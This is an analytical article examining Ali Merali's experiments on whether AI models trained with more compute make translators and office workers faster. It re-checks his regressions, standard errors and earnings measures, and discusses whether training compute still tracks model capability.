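# Merali's translation experiment and the scaling of worker productivity with AI training compute

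## What the experiment asked and how it was run

In 2024 Ali Merali, an economist at Yale University, ran an experiment to test whether people work faster and better with AI models that took more computation to train. He gave professional translators one of thirteen large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), timed them, hired graders to mark the translations, and paid the translators partly by grade. His main finding is that translation time fell by about 12% for each tenfold increase in the computation used to train the model. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, funded the work. Merali released the paper in September 2024 and a second version in December, which adds an estimate of how further growth in models would affect productivity across the US economy.

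### From a model's loss to a worker's output

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers count it in floating point operations, or FLOP. *Estimation*, the notes to the research organisation Epoch AI's public database of AI models, uses the same unit. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

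In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, that a model's loss falls in a regular way as its training compute grows. Loss is a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. The relation is a power law:

L = a · C^(−b)

Here L is the loss, C is the compute, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from models they have already trained. Multiplying C by ten multiplies the loss by 10^(−b) at any scale, so a developer can forecast a big model's loss before paying to train it. A "scaling law" is any regular, measured relation of this kind between training inputs and model performance.

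The power law doesn't show how a fall in loss will affect a translator's work. It might make the translator much faster, or it might improve the model in ways a translator never notices. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), a follow-up with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, still described the link between loss and productivity as an open question.

Earlier workplace studies mostly compared workers who had an AI tool with workers who did not. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang studied professional writing, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied call centres, and others studied programmers and management consultants. These comparisons measure the value of a particular tool at a particular date, but not whether the next model will add anything. Merali instead varied the amount of training compute, much as a medical researcher varies a dose,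 and estimated the change in time, grade or earnings for each tenfold increase.

### The experiment, step by step

Merali used freelancing websites such as Freelancer and Fiverr to recruit people who translate from English into Spanish, Arabic or Hindi. To qualify, a translator had to work professionally, have done paid translation in the past year, meet a language proficiency standard, and agree to let him monitor their use of the AI model. Over 70% of the participants had at least three years of professional experience, and just over a third had five or more. On average, they rated their familiarity with AI translation tools at 4.15 out of 5.

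Each translator first translated a text without AI or any other software. Merali used this baseline task to measure skill, and he excluded the later results of anyone whose baseline translation was not good enough. Since nobody had help on this task, excluding people based on it cannot favour one model over another.

Five more tasks followed. Each text was a single paragraph of roughly 70 to 115 words, which took an unaided translator about ten minutes. One was the summary of an economics paper, which claimed that American drug prices would fall by half if the richest countries all paid the same price for each drug. Another was a literary passage in which a narrator planning a "book of windows" looks back on a period that the narrator and a partner no longer discuss. The translators rated the tasks 3.53 out of 5 for similarity to their professional work. Much of what they do professionally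 doesn't come up in translating a single paragraph, such as keeping terms consistent through a long contract or asking a client what an ambiguous clause means.

For these five tasks, a computer randomly assigned translators to one of the thirteen models or to the control group, which worked without an AI model. Translators with a model did a practice task first, so that they could learn what it was good for and Merali could check that they were using it.

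The abstract's count of 1,800 tasks is six for each of 300 translators. Excluding the 300 baseline tasks leaves 1,500 for analysis, of which 1,392 were done with help from a model and 108 by the control group. In the public registration of the trial reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* (2024), Merali planned to split the translators into fourteen equal groups "in each follow-up task", but he listed the individual as the unit of randomization. Translators probably changed groups from task to task, because the control group's total would be a multiple of five if each translator had stayed in one group for all five tasks, and 108 is not. Changing groups would also explain why they practised before each task, and it spreads quick and slow translators across all the models. The 1,500 tasks are not independent observations, because each translator supplied five of them.

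Three professional translators, with more than five years' experience on average, graded each translation on a seven-point scale, and Merali took the mean. Graders could double their pay if their grades came close to the average of the other graders' grades. This bonus discourages careless grading, but it may also pull grades toward the middle, because a grader who thinks a translation is brilliant has a better chance of earning the bonus by guessing what the others will give it. That would shrink any difference between models.

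The translators earned a flat $10 for completing all six tasks to a satisfactory standard (a grade of 2 or more), plus $2 for each task with a grade of 6 or higher, for a maximum of $22. Merali's preferred measure of productivity is earnings per minute, which is total pay divided by the time spent. This measure combines speed and quality, but once a translation is satisfactory, quality affects it only through the bonus. The flat pay comes to $1.67 a task, and a bonus raises that to $3.67, or 2.2 times as much (own calculation from the pay rules). A translation graded 6.0 therefore earns more than twice as much as one graded 5.9, which earns the same as one graded 2. Because the average grade was below 5, a better model could improve many translations without raising anyone's pay.

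### Thirteen unnamed models

Merali does not name the thirteen models or list their training compute. His charts place them on a logarithmic axis that runs from about 3 × 10²³ to 10²⁶ FLOP, and he describes the range as just over two orders of magnitude.

He also states his results per "GPT-jump", the roughly 70-fold increase in training compute between successively numbered GPT models. A 70-fold increase equals 1.85 tenfold steps (own calculation), so the whole experiment covers little more than one GPT-jump. Projections two or three jumps ahead therefore extrapolate beyond the data.

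A GPT-jump is best read as a fixed 70-fold increase in training compute, because OpenAI's version numbers no longer reliably track compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI historically raised compute by around 100 times with each whole-number generation, until GPT-5. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 and put its effort into post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned to predict text. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of the later GPT-6 Astra, as Artificial Analysis notes in *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, so one of the usual ways of estimating its compute is unavailable.

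Developers of closed models seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI calculates it from a model's size and amount of training data, or from the hardware and how long it ran. When it knows neither, it infers compute from the model's scores on standard tests, which is how it estimated 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Epoch's researchers tried this method on models whose compute they knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. On a logarithmic axis covering a hundredfold range of compute, an error of that size moves a model by about a sixth of the axis (own calculation). Epoch labels some estimates in its database "speculative", which means they may be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction.

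Merali does not say which compute estimates he used. Random errors in them would flatten the slope and hide part of a real relation. If some of the estimates came from test scores, the compute axis partly measures how good those models are, which makes a link with translators' performance less surprising and less informative about compute.

Training compute can be defined in more than one way. Epoch AI counts only the final training run, not the experiments that led up to it. It also raises the question of whether to count a larger model's compute when a small model learns from text the larger one wrote.

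### What random assignment settles and what it leaves open

Outside an experiment, translators choose their own tools. The most motivated or skilled may pick the best model, so a researcher comparing users of different models could mistake differences between the users for differences between the models. With random assignment, any difference in speed between translators given different models comes from the models or from chance.

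But Merali randomized workers across models. He did not, and could not, randomize compute across models that were otherwise the same. A model with more compute behind it may also come from a different developer, have a later release date, or have learned from better data with more Hindi and Arabic in it. Suppose that the logarithm of task time changes by β for each tenfold increase in compute and by γ for each year of better methods, and that in the sample a model with ten times the compute is on average δ years newer. A regression of log time on compute alone then gives

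β + γδ

and not β. With δ above zero, the slope credits compute with gains that came from better methods. With δ below zero, as it would be if the sample mixed old, large models with efficient new small ones, the slope sells compute short. Without the names of the models a reader cannot work out δ. In his 2025 study of other professions, Merali used the models' release dates to try to separate the two.

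This mixture is less of a problem for forecasting, because the combined slope is the right one to project if future models add compute and better methods in the same proportion as these thirteen did. That is a strong assumption, and GPT-5 is evidence against it. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 still did better on many useful tasks, such as coding.

A cleaner test would have used one developer's models in several sizes, such as Meta's Llama 3 family. Epoch AI lists three of these models at 7.2 × 10²³, 6.3 × 10²⁴ and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a 53-fold range (own calculation). But this test would have compared three models instead of thirteen, and Meta released the largest of the three on 23 July 2024, the day after the trial's planned start.

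The control group worked unaided, but many professional translators normally use software, including machine translation that they then correct. Comparing AI help with no help therefore overstates what a typical translator would gain by switching to a language model. This problem does not affect the slope, which Merali estimates only from the tasks in which translators had a model. The slope is more vulnerable to cheating, however. Merali could monitor what translators did with the model he gave them, but a freelancer at home with a weak model had an incentive to open a better one in another window. If some did, the weak models look better than they are and the true slope is steeper than the measured one.

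The largest gap in the design is that no group measured the models' output without a human. A translator who uses a strong model, finishes quickly and gets a high grade may have corrected a good draft efficiently, or may have pasted in the model's text and added nothing. The experiment measures how far AI raises a worker's productivity in the first case, but how nearly AI can replace the worker in the second, where the recorded time is mostly reading time. Filling the gap would have required little extra grading. One translation per model for each of five texts in three languages comes to 195 texts (own calculation), on top of the 1,800 that the graders were already marking. Merali did collect and grade AI-only answers for some of the tasks in the 2025 study.

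### The plan and the finished study

Merali registered the trial on 9 July 2024 and planned to run it from 22 July to 9 August. Registration records a researcher's plans before the data come in, so that readers can tell a planned test from a pattern noticed afterwards. Merali planned for 336 translators, 112 in each language, which would have given 120 tasks in each of the fourteen groups. With 300 translators, the average is about 107 tasks per group (own calculation), which makes the estimates slightly less precise.

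The public pre-registration entry lists productivity by the logarithm of model compute as the main outcome, so Merali had chosen that comparison in advance. The entry refers to an analysis plan for the definition of productivity, but that plan is not public. Merali describes earnings per minute as his preferred, pre-registered measure, but outside readers cannot verify that it was pre-registered.

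The registration lists three primary outcomes. The paper reports the effect of compute on productivity and whether that effect differs with a translator's baseline ability. It does not report the third, whether the effect differs with the complexity of the task, which Merali meant to test by comparing languages. Scores differed a great deal between languages. With the model's compute and the text held equal, Arabic translations scored about 1.6 points lower than Spanish ones on the seven-point scale, and Hindi translations 0.6 points higher, though some of that may reflect stricter or more lenient graders. Whatever the cause, a bonus that starts at 6 was much harder to reach in Arabic than in Hindi. Merali's regressions allow each language its own average level but assume that compute has the same effect in all three, so a gain that came mostly from one language would look like a gain for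 translators in general.

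## Fitting the slope and checking the figures

### With a model and without one

Translators took an average of 600.7 seconds per text without AI and 413.8 seconds with one of the thirteen models, a reduction of 31.1%. Merali reports a p-value of 0.000 for the difference, rounded to three decimal places. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the models had no effect, and economists usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The size of the saving is less certain. Only 108 tasks were done without AI, and the 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 14% to 48% (own calculation).

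AI probably raised translation quality a little. The average grade was 4.51 without AI and 4.71 with it, a difference Merali reports as not significant (p = 0.148). But a second regression in the same table, which controls for language and text, estimates the difference at 0.24 points, with a p-value of about 0.02 (own calculation). Grades varied so much between languages that the simple comparison mostly picked up noise.

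### The slope for each tenfold step

Merali measured the effect of compute by fitting regression lines to the 1,392 AI-assisted tasks. He converted each slope into a GPT-jump by multiplying it by 1.845, the base-10 logarithm of 70.

| Outcome | Per tenfold increase in compute | Per GPT-jump |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 12.3% less | 22.7% less |
| Grade | 0.25 points higher (0.18 standard deviations) | 0.46 points higher (0.33 standard deviations) |
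| Earnings per minute | 16.1% more | 29.7% more |

The grade line helps to explain why "any AI" had such a small effect on quality. The line predicts an average grade of 4.51 at 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as for translators with no AI, and 5.03 at 10²⁶ FLOP (own calculation). Translators with the smallest models worked faster than the control group but did not get better grades.

Multiplying the 12.3% saving by 1.845 assumes that each tenfold increase in compute removes the same share of the original time. If each increase instead removed 12.3% of the remaining time, a GPT-jump would save 21.5% rather than 22.7%. The difference is small for one jump, but over five jumps multiplication gives an impossible saving of more than 100%, while compounding gives about 70% (own calculations).

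### A straight line or a constant percentage

Merali's main regression for time, before he adjusts for language and text, is

time = 1,686.8 − 51.35 × log₁₀(C)

where time is in seconds and C is the model's training compute in FLOP. For a model at 10²⁴ FLOP this gives 1,686.8 − 1,232.4, or 454 seconds. At 10²⁵ FLOP it gives 403 seconds. Each tenfold step removes the same 51 seconds, wherever it starts. The headline 12.3% is this step (50.9 seconds after the adjustment) divided by the average time of 413.8 seconds. A label inside the chart in Merali's first version reads 12.65%, a small discrepancy that he does not explain.

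On the fitted line, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the time by the same number of seconds, so the percentage cut grows as the time shrinks. The cut is 11% between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP and 26% between 10²⁹ and 10³⁰. The line gives 146 seconds at 10³⁰ FLOP and reaches zero just short of 10³³.

The December version adds a regression on the natural logarithm of time. Its slope is −0.0956 (p about 0.01), and e^(−0.0956) is 0.909, so each tenfold increase in training compute cuts translation time by about 9%. In this form, translation time keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. The table compares the two forms, with the second set to match the first at 10²⁵ FLOP (own calculations).

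| Training compute (FLOP) | 51 seconds less per step | 9% less per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 454 seconds | 443 seconds |
| 10²⁵ | 403 seconds | 403 seconds |
| 10²⁶ | 352 seconds | 366 seconds |
| 10²⁸ | 249 seconds | 303 seconds |
| 10³⁰ | 146 seconds | 250 seconds |
| 10³³ | below zero | 188 seconds |

Over the range of the experiment, the two fits never differ by more than about 15 seconds, because a gentle curve is nearly straight over a short range. The data therefore cannot show which is right, but by 10³⁰ FLOP they differ by more than a minute and a half per text. Neither is believable at much higher compute, because a translator who checks the model's work has to read the original and the translation, which takes a minimum amount of time however good the model is.

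The gap between 12.3% and 9% comes mostly from how the two regressions weight the tasks. When time is measured in seconds, a 10% saving on a twenty-minute translation counts four times as much as a 10% saving on a five-minute one, whereas the two count equally when the regression uses the logarithm of time. The 12.3% is therefore closer to the saving in total hours, and the 9% to the saving on a typical task. The 9% is also the figure to compare with Merali's 2025 study, which uses the logarithm of time. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Merali instead compares the later result with the 12.3%.

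### Slower and faster translators

Merali also split the translators at the median time on the baseline task. For each tenfold increase in compute, the slower half cut their time by 21.1% and the faster half by 4.9%. He concludes that lower-skilled workers gain more than four times as much from larger models, which could narrow wage gaps.

In seconds, the savings are 90.2 for the slower half and 20.8 for the faster half. Dividing both by 427 seconds, the average over all 1,500 tasks, reproduces his percentages exactly (own calculation). But the two halves worked at very different speeds, so a common average flatters the slower half and shortchanges the faster one. Without adjustment for language and text, the lines for the two groups are

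slower half: time = 2,812.1 − 89.2 × log₁₀(C)

faster half: time = 796.7 − 22.7 × log₁₀(C)

At about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the sample's average on a logarithmic scale, these give 600 seconds for the slower half of translators and 233 seconds for the faster half. The slower half saved about 15% of their time per tenfold increase in training compute, and the faster half about 10% (own calculation). The slower half took 2.6 times as long as the faster half before such an increase and 2.4 times as long after it, so the gap narrowed far less than the fourfold difference in seconds saved suggests.

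The slope for the faster half is about as large as its standard error, which measures how far an estimate would typically move if Merali repeated the experiment with new translators. That slope alone is compatible with no gain. The difference between the halves is significant in seconds (p = 0.017), but Merali does not test it in percentages. A rough calculation from his table gives a difference of five percentage points, with a standard error of about nine. That standard error is probably too high, because the calculation assumes that times were as scattered in the faster half as in the slower half, but the evidence for any proportional difference is still weak.

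"Skill" here means speed on a single paragraph. A careful translator who checked every term counts as low-skilled, and so does one who was interrupted. A translator who secretly used their own AI on the baseline task would count as highly skilled and would have little to gain from the model Merali assigned.

### How precise the slopes are

Taken at face value, the standard errors give a 95% interval of 5% to 20% for the time saved per tenfold step, or 2% to 15% in the logarithmic version. For earnings per minute, the interval is 4% to 28%. The grade slope is the most precise of the three, at 0.19 to 0.31 points (own calculations). Merali's text reports a p-value of 0.001 for the earnings result, but the slope in his table is only about 2.5 times its standard error, which implies a p-value of about 0.01.

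These intervals are probably too narrow, because a translator who is quick on one task tends to be quick on the other four. Economists normally allow for this by "clustering" the standard errors by person. Merali does not state whether he did, but his tables contain enough to check. In a regression with a single explanatory variable, ordinary standard errors satisfy

t² = R² × (n − 2) / (1 − R²)

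where t is the slope divided by its standard error, R² is the share of the variation that compute accounts for, and n is the number of tasks. For time the two sides are 10.5 and 10.5, for grades 34.2 and 34.2, and for earnings 6.5 and 6.4 (own calculation). Clustered standard errors would match like this only by coincidence, so he almost certainly treated every task as independent.

How much this matters depends on how he assigned the models. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, give the correction for a simple case. The true variance of the slope is the ordinary one multiplied by

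1 + (M − 1)ρ

where M is the number of observations per cluster and ρ is the correlation between their contributions to the estimate. Suppose each translator kept one model throughout, which would leave about 21 translators per model. With five tasks each and a correlation of 0.5, the variance triples. The p-value for the time slope rises from 0.001 to about 0.06, and the one for earnings from 0.01 to about 0.14 (own calculation). The grade slope would still be clearly significant.

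If translators changed models between tasks, as the task counts suggest, the problem is much smaller, because a quick translator then makes several models look faster, not just one. The standard errors may still need some correction. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that the decision should depend on how researchers drew the sample and assigned the treatment. Merali drew 300 translators from a much larger population and took several tasks from each, which is clustered sampling. If some translators benefit from compute more than others, ordinary standard errors can make the estimate for translators in general look more precise than it is.

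The small number of models is a more serious limit, and changing models between tasks does not fix it. Individual times scatter around the regression line by about 496 seconds, and each model has about 107 tasks, so a model's average time varies by about 48 seconds by chance (own calculation). That is nearly as large as the effect of a tenfold increase in compute. Models also have quirks that affect everyone who uses them. For example, one may be bad at Hindi, and another may add a lot of commentary around its translation. If such quirks make up 1% of the variance in times, the formula above, with each model as a cluster of 107 tasks, doubles the variance of the slope. The quirks would be part of the result if the aim were only to assess these thirteen models, but a scaling law is supposed to hold for other models too.

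MacKinnon and colleagues warn that with so few clusters, even clustered standard errors tend to be too small. They suggest deleting each cluster in turn and estimating the slope again. Here that would take thirteen regressions and show whether one unusual model at the end of the range produces much of the result. Merali does not report this check.

The recorded times also add noise. For *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021) had professional translators correct the output of thirteen English-to-Czech machine translation systems. Better systems needed fewer corrections, but their quality was not straightforwardly linked to the time translators spent. Some translators had taken breaks in the middle of a document, so the researchers capped thinking time at ten seconds per word, and they found that the choice of filter significantly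 affected the result. Merali does not mention a filter. His times have a scatter of 496 seconds around an average of 414, which means that some translators took a very long time, and a few long breaks could change the slope of a line fitted to times in seconds. Taking logarithms reduces the influence of such breaks, which is a reason to prefer the 9% figure to the 12.3%.

### What earnings per minute measures

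Earnings per minute averaged $1.18, and each tenfold increase in compute added $0.19, or 16.1%. Most of that increase could come from faster work rather than better grades. If pay per text stayed the same and time per text fell by 12.3%, earnings per minute would rise by 14% (own calculation).

The average of $1.18 a minute is surprisingly high. Translators earned $1.67 per text, or $3.67 with the quality bonus. A translator who won the bonus every time and worked at the average pace of 6.9 minutes per text would make only $0.53 a minute (own calculation). Unless Merali counted pay differently from the way he describes it, very fast submissions must have raised the average a lot. Suppose three translations earn no bonus and take ten minutes, ten minutes and thirty seconds. They earn $0.17, $0.17 and $3.33 a minute, and the average of those rates is $1.22, but total pay divided by total time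 is $0.24 a minute. Hardly anyone can translate a hundred words in thirty seconds, so a submission that fast is most likely the model's own text, pasted in, and averaging the rates gives such submissions the most weight.

Differences between the languages suggest the same thing. With compute and text held equal, Hindi translators earned $1.48 more per minute than Spanish ones, although their average time was only 29 seconds shorter, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the logarithmic regression, Hindi times were 43% shorter (own calculation). Both results can be true if many Hindi submissions were extremely quick and a few were very slow. Arabic translators earned almost exactly the same per minute as Spanish ones despite getting much lower grades, so the measure barely reflected a very large difference in quality.

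In Merali's 2025 study, too, access to AI raised average earnings per minute before bonuses by 81% but cut average time by at most a tenth, and the reduction in time was not significant. Dividing total pay by total time for each model would make the measure much less sensitive to a handful of very fast submissions.

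## Whether the slope holds for other work and newer models

### A second experiment with office workers

Language models are unusually good at translation, so the slope for translators may not carry over to other jobs. In his 2025 study of professional tasks, Merali ran a similar experiment with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. He found most of them through Prolific, a website that recruits people for online research. Participants had to earn more than $40,000 a year and have at least a year's experience, and about 90% of applicants failed the screening survey.

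Each participant did one of nine tasks, either unaided or with one of thirteen models, which ranged from Meta's Llama 2 to OpenAI's GPT-5. Some tasks were mostly analysis and writing, such as interpreting a statistical test. Merali calls the others "agentic", because they took several steps with outside tools. In one, a manager rewrote a junior analyst's unreliable report on Greece as a site for textile manufacturing, checking it against two International Monetary Fund documents. The average task took about 26 minutes. Participants earned $15 for a grade of at least 2 out of 7, and another $15 for a grade of at least 5.

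Merali reports that access to any AI raised base earnings per minute by 81.3%, from $0.69 to $1.24. The $0.69 is the constant in a regression that adjusts for profession and task, not the control group's average, and it almost certainly describes one reference task. In the unadjusted regression in the same table, the control group's average is $0.98 and the gain is $0.49, or 50%. Dividing the adjusted gain of $0.56 by $0.98 gives 57% (own calculations). The reported 146% rise in earnings with bonuses falls to between 70% and 80% when recalculated in the same way.

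Even the 50% figure is an average of individual rates, so it has the same weakness as the average in the translation study. Average time fell only from 1,600 to 1,499 seconds, so base pay divided by total time rose by about 7% (own calculation).

### Newer models and larger models

Merali's headline result is that each year of model progress, measured by release date, cut task time by about 8% (p about 0.04). Merali counted months from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and put the control group at month zero, which treats working without AI as working with a very old model. Because the control group is about a third of the sample, the fitted line would slope even if every model helped equally.

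It is possible to work out how much. Let d be the one-off effect of having any AI, p the share of people who had it, and m and v the average and variance of the models' release months. With no improvement from one model to the next, the regression would still find a monthly trend of

d · (1 − p) · m / (v + (1 − p) · m²)

Merali does not list the release dates. If they are spread evenly between Llama 2 (month 8) and GPT-5 (month 33), the trend is about 0.036 × d per month. The table compares this trend with what he reports (own calculations).

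| Outcome | Effect of any AI | Monthly trend from that effect alone | Monthly trend reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base earnings per minute | $0.56 | $0.020 | $0.019 |
| Earnings per minute with bonuses | $1.06 | $0.038 | $0.037 |
| Grade, non-agentic tasks | 0.82 points | 0.030 points | 0.032 points |

The trends in earnings and grades are almost exactly what a single jump from no AI to any AI would produce, so they are little evidence that newer models helped these workers more than older ones. Using any AI cut time by roughly 9%, which would account for only about half of the trend in time. A regression on release date among AI users alone would show whether newer models helped more, but the paper's tables do not include one.

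Among the 316 tasks done with AI, each tenfold increase in training compute was associated with about 6% less time (p about 0.31). The 95% interval runs from 16% less time to 6% more (own calculation). The estimated saving per tenfold increase was about 9% for managers and data analysts, while consultants took slightly longer with models trained with more compute. None of these three results is statistically significant.

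The comparable figure for translators is the 9% from the logarithmic regression. The two estimates are close, but the one for other work is too imprecise to rule out no effect, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the translation slope. With this much scatter in task times, an experiment would need roughly 2,400 AI-assisted tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6% slope (own calculation).

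Merali registered a different study in May 2025. He planned to test sixteen models and five professions, including solicitors and software engineers, with 250 people each doing three tasks after a baseline test. The finished study has twice as many people but about 480 graded tasks instead of 750. The paper does not explain the changes, and it cites a different registration number. The main registered test was log productivity against log training compute, so the result with p of about 0.31 is the main result. The full analysis plan is not public, and the public entry does not mention release dates. The entry also lists a second test, of whether compute helps weaker workers more, which the paper does not report.

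Researchers have also looked for scaling laws in how AI affects people outside work. Merali cites one example, Hackenburg and colleagues' *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024). In a log law, each tenfold increase in scale changes the result by about the same amount, as in the line Merali fitted to translation times. But a similar shape in persuasion isn't evidence of how steep the line should be for office work.

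### How much of the gain comes from compute

Merali used the two slopes to divide the yearly gain between training compute and algorithmic progress. Compute grew about 6.1-fold a year over the sample period, so the calculation is

total: 0.0069 per month × 12 ≈ 0.083

compute: 0.0608 × log₁₀(6.1) ≈ 0.048

algorithmic progress: 0.083 − 0.048 = 0.035

These are changes in the logarithm of time, which are close to percentage changes when they are this small. Compute's share is about 58%, as stated in the paper's discussion, though the abstract gives 56%.

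All the uncertainty in the compute slope carries over to the remainder. Even if the yearly total were exactly right, the 95% interval for compute's share would run from below zero to about 170% (own calculation), so the data are compatible with compute contributing all of that total or none of it.

The two slopes come from different samples, so more data alone would not fix the calculation. Only the total slope includes the control group, which probably inflates it. The compute slope also does not control for release date, so it may already include some of the algorithmic progress that Merali tries to find by subtraction. He describes a regression that includes both compute and release date, which is the right approach, but the paper has no table for it.

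There may be no clean split between gains from compute and gains from better methods, because many improvements in method help more in larger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. The gain at the larger size requires both the design and the compute.

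### Better models, the same grades

For the non-agentic tasks, Merali also had experts grade answers that models wrote alone, which the translation study did not do. Each tenfold increase in training compute raised these grades by 0.51 points (p < 0.01). The best models averaged above 6 out of 7, but their scores are partly due to luck, since the eleven models wrote 109 answers in total, about ten each.

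People working with the models showed no such improvement. They averaged 4.34 whichever model they had, compared with 3.52 for unaided participants. On Merali's fitted line, a model working alone reaches 4.34 at about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 5.0 at 10²⁶ (own calculation). Participants improved weak models' answers but made strong models' answers worse.

The contrast is probably real. The slope for assisted grades is −0.03, with a 95% interval of about −0.33 to 0.27, and its difference from 0.51 has a p-value of about 0.01 (own calculations). It is less certain that the assisted slope is flat. In the translation study, assisted grades rose by 0.25 points per tenfold increase in training compute, which is just inside the interval, so the two experiments' results for assisted work may be consistent. Any real difference could have arisen because translators can check each sentence against the original,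 which may make a good draft easier to recognise, and because some of them probably pasted in the model's text unchanged.

Merali suggests that people can improve only work slightly better than their own and make much better work worse, bringing it closer to their own level. His data also fit other explanations. Participants may have given the model only part of the instructions, in which case its drafts would have been worse than the answers it wrote alone. Some may have barely used it: they rated their use at 3.59 out of 5 on average. Merali also paid nothing for submissions graded 0 or 1 and lists "evidence of bot usage" among the usual reasons for such a grade, so some participants may have rewritten good answers for fear of losing their pay. The paper tests none of these explanations, though the website let Merali monitor how people used the models, and comparing the drafts with the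 final submissions would help distinguish some of them.

Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, offer a more formal account. In their model, a worker spends a fixed time t₀ setting up each project, the AI attempts it, and the worker spends time t checking and correcting the result. The project succeeds with probability

1 − e^(−αs − t)

where s is the AI's scale on a logarithmic axis and α is how well scale turns into success on this kind of task. More checking makes success likelier but leaves time for fewer projects. The worker chooses t to complete as many successful projects as possible, knowing s but guessing α.

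A worker who underestimates the AI checks too much and gains less from each improvement in it. A worker who overestimates it checks too little, and over some range a larger AI then makes the pair less productive. With t₀ = 1, a worker alone succeeds on 68% of projects. If the AI has αs = 0.3, a worker who judges it accurately spends less time checking and succeeds on 63%, but completes 17% more successful projects than when working alone. A worker who believes αs is 0.6 succeeds on 38%, and total output is barely higher than with no AI (own calculations).

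So quality per project can stall or fall even when the worker judges the AI correctly, because the worker takes the benefit as speed. This could plausibly explain Merali's flat grades, but not his finding that participants did worse than the best AI models. In Qi and Wang's model, checking can only help, so a human and an AI together never do worse than the AI alone. Merali also did not report what participants believed about the ability of the AI they used. They rated its helpfulness at 3.58 out of 5 on average, and breaking those ratings down by AI model would be an easy first check.

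### Tasks that needed tools

AI access raised total earnings by $1.58 a minute on non-agentic tasks but only $0.34 on agentic ones (p = 0.043 for the difference). Merali cautions that participants used a text chat interface with limited access to tools. For example, one agentic task was to make a Gantt chart (a project timetable) in a spreadsheet and email it, and participants still had to build the chart themselves even if the chatbot described it.

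He also reports that newer models cut time by 10.7% a year on non-agentic tasks and 4.8% on agentic ones. That gap nearly disappears when he adjusts for participants' backgrounds, and the compute slopes are about equal, at 5% and 7% less time per tenfold increase in compute (own calculation). The evidence therefore suggests that the two kinds of task differ in how much having a chatbot helps, but there is little sign that agentic work benefits less from scaling. The experiment did not test systems that can open files and operate software themselves.

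### Whether training compute is still the right measure

Merali's horizontal axis, training compute, works best when more compute reliably means a more useful model. That link was loose from 2023 to 2025, at least at OpenAI. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, reports its models' pretraining loss, which is the loss before any later refinement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that this loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and credits most of the progress to post-training and to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

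GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, for example, had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Pretraining loss does not depend on that stage, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The professional-tasks study covers almost exactly this period, so its compute axis may miss much of what changed between the models.

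Pretraining has since sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Part of this acceleration may be OpenAI catching up. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once.

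Broad capability indexes show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers suggest models also differ in how well they use a longer output, so a model can improve on tests while its loss barely moves, or the reverse. Most of the gains in 2023–2025 models came after pretraining, so a slope estimated from those models may not fit models that improve in a different way.

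Run-time compute is a further complication, because a user can often get a better answer from the same model by making it reason for longer, with no change in training compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that longer reasoning and heavier reinforcement learning arrived within the same few months, which makes their effects hard to separate in past data. The wait for longer reasoning may also count against the model in a timed experiment.

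Agents make the slope's other axis, time per task, harder to apply. METR measures an agent's "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human time, that it completes half the time when working alone. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length doubled every four months in METR's original measurements, an eightfold increase each year. Merali's much smaller figure of 8% a year measures the reduction in time per task, so the two aren't directly comparable. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes, about five times the length of Merali's average task. Extending an agent's horizon from two hours to sixteen doesn't make a 26-minute task much shorter, particularly if a person still has to read the result.

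Time horizons also exaggerate progress on ordinary work because most of METR's tasks are in software, and a computer can usually score them. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that timing people is getting harder because many developers now run agents on several tasks at once. A developer who supervises four jobs for an hour has no obvious "time per task", so output per working day would be a better measure.

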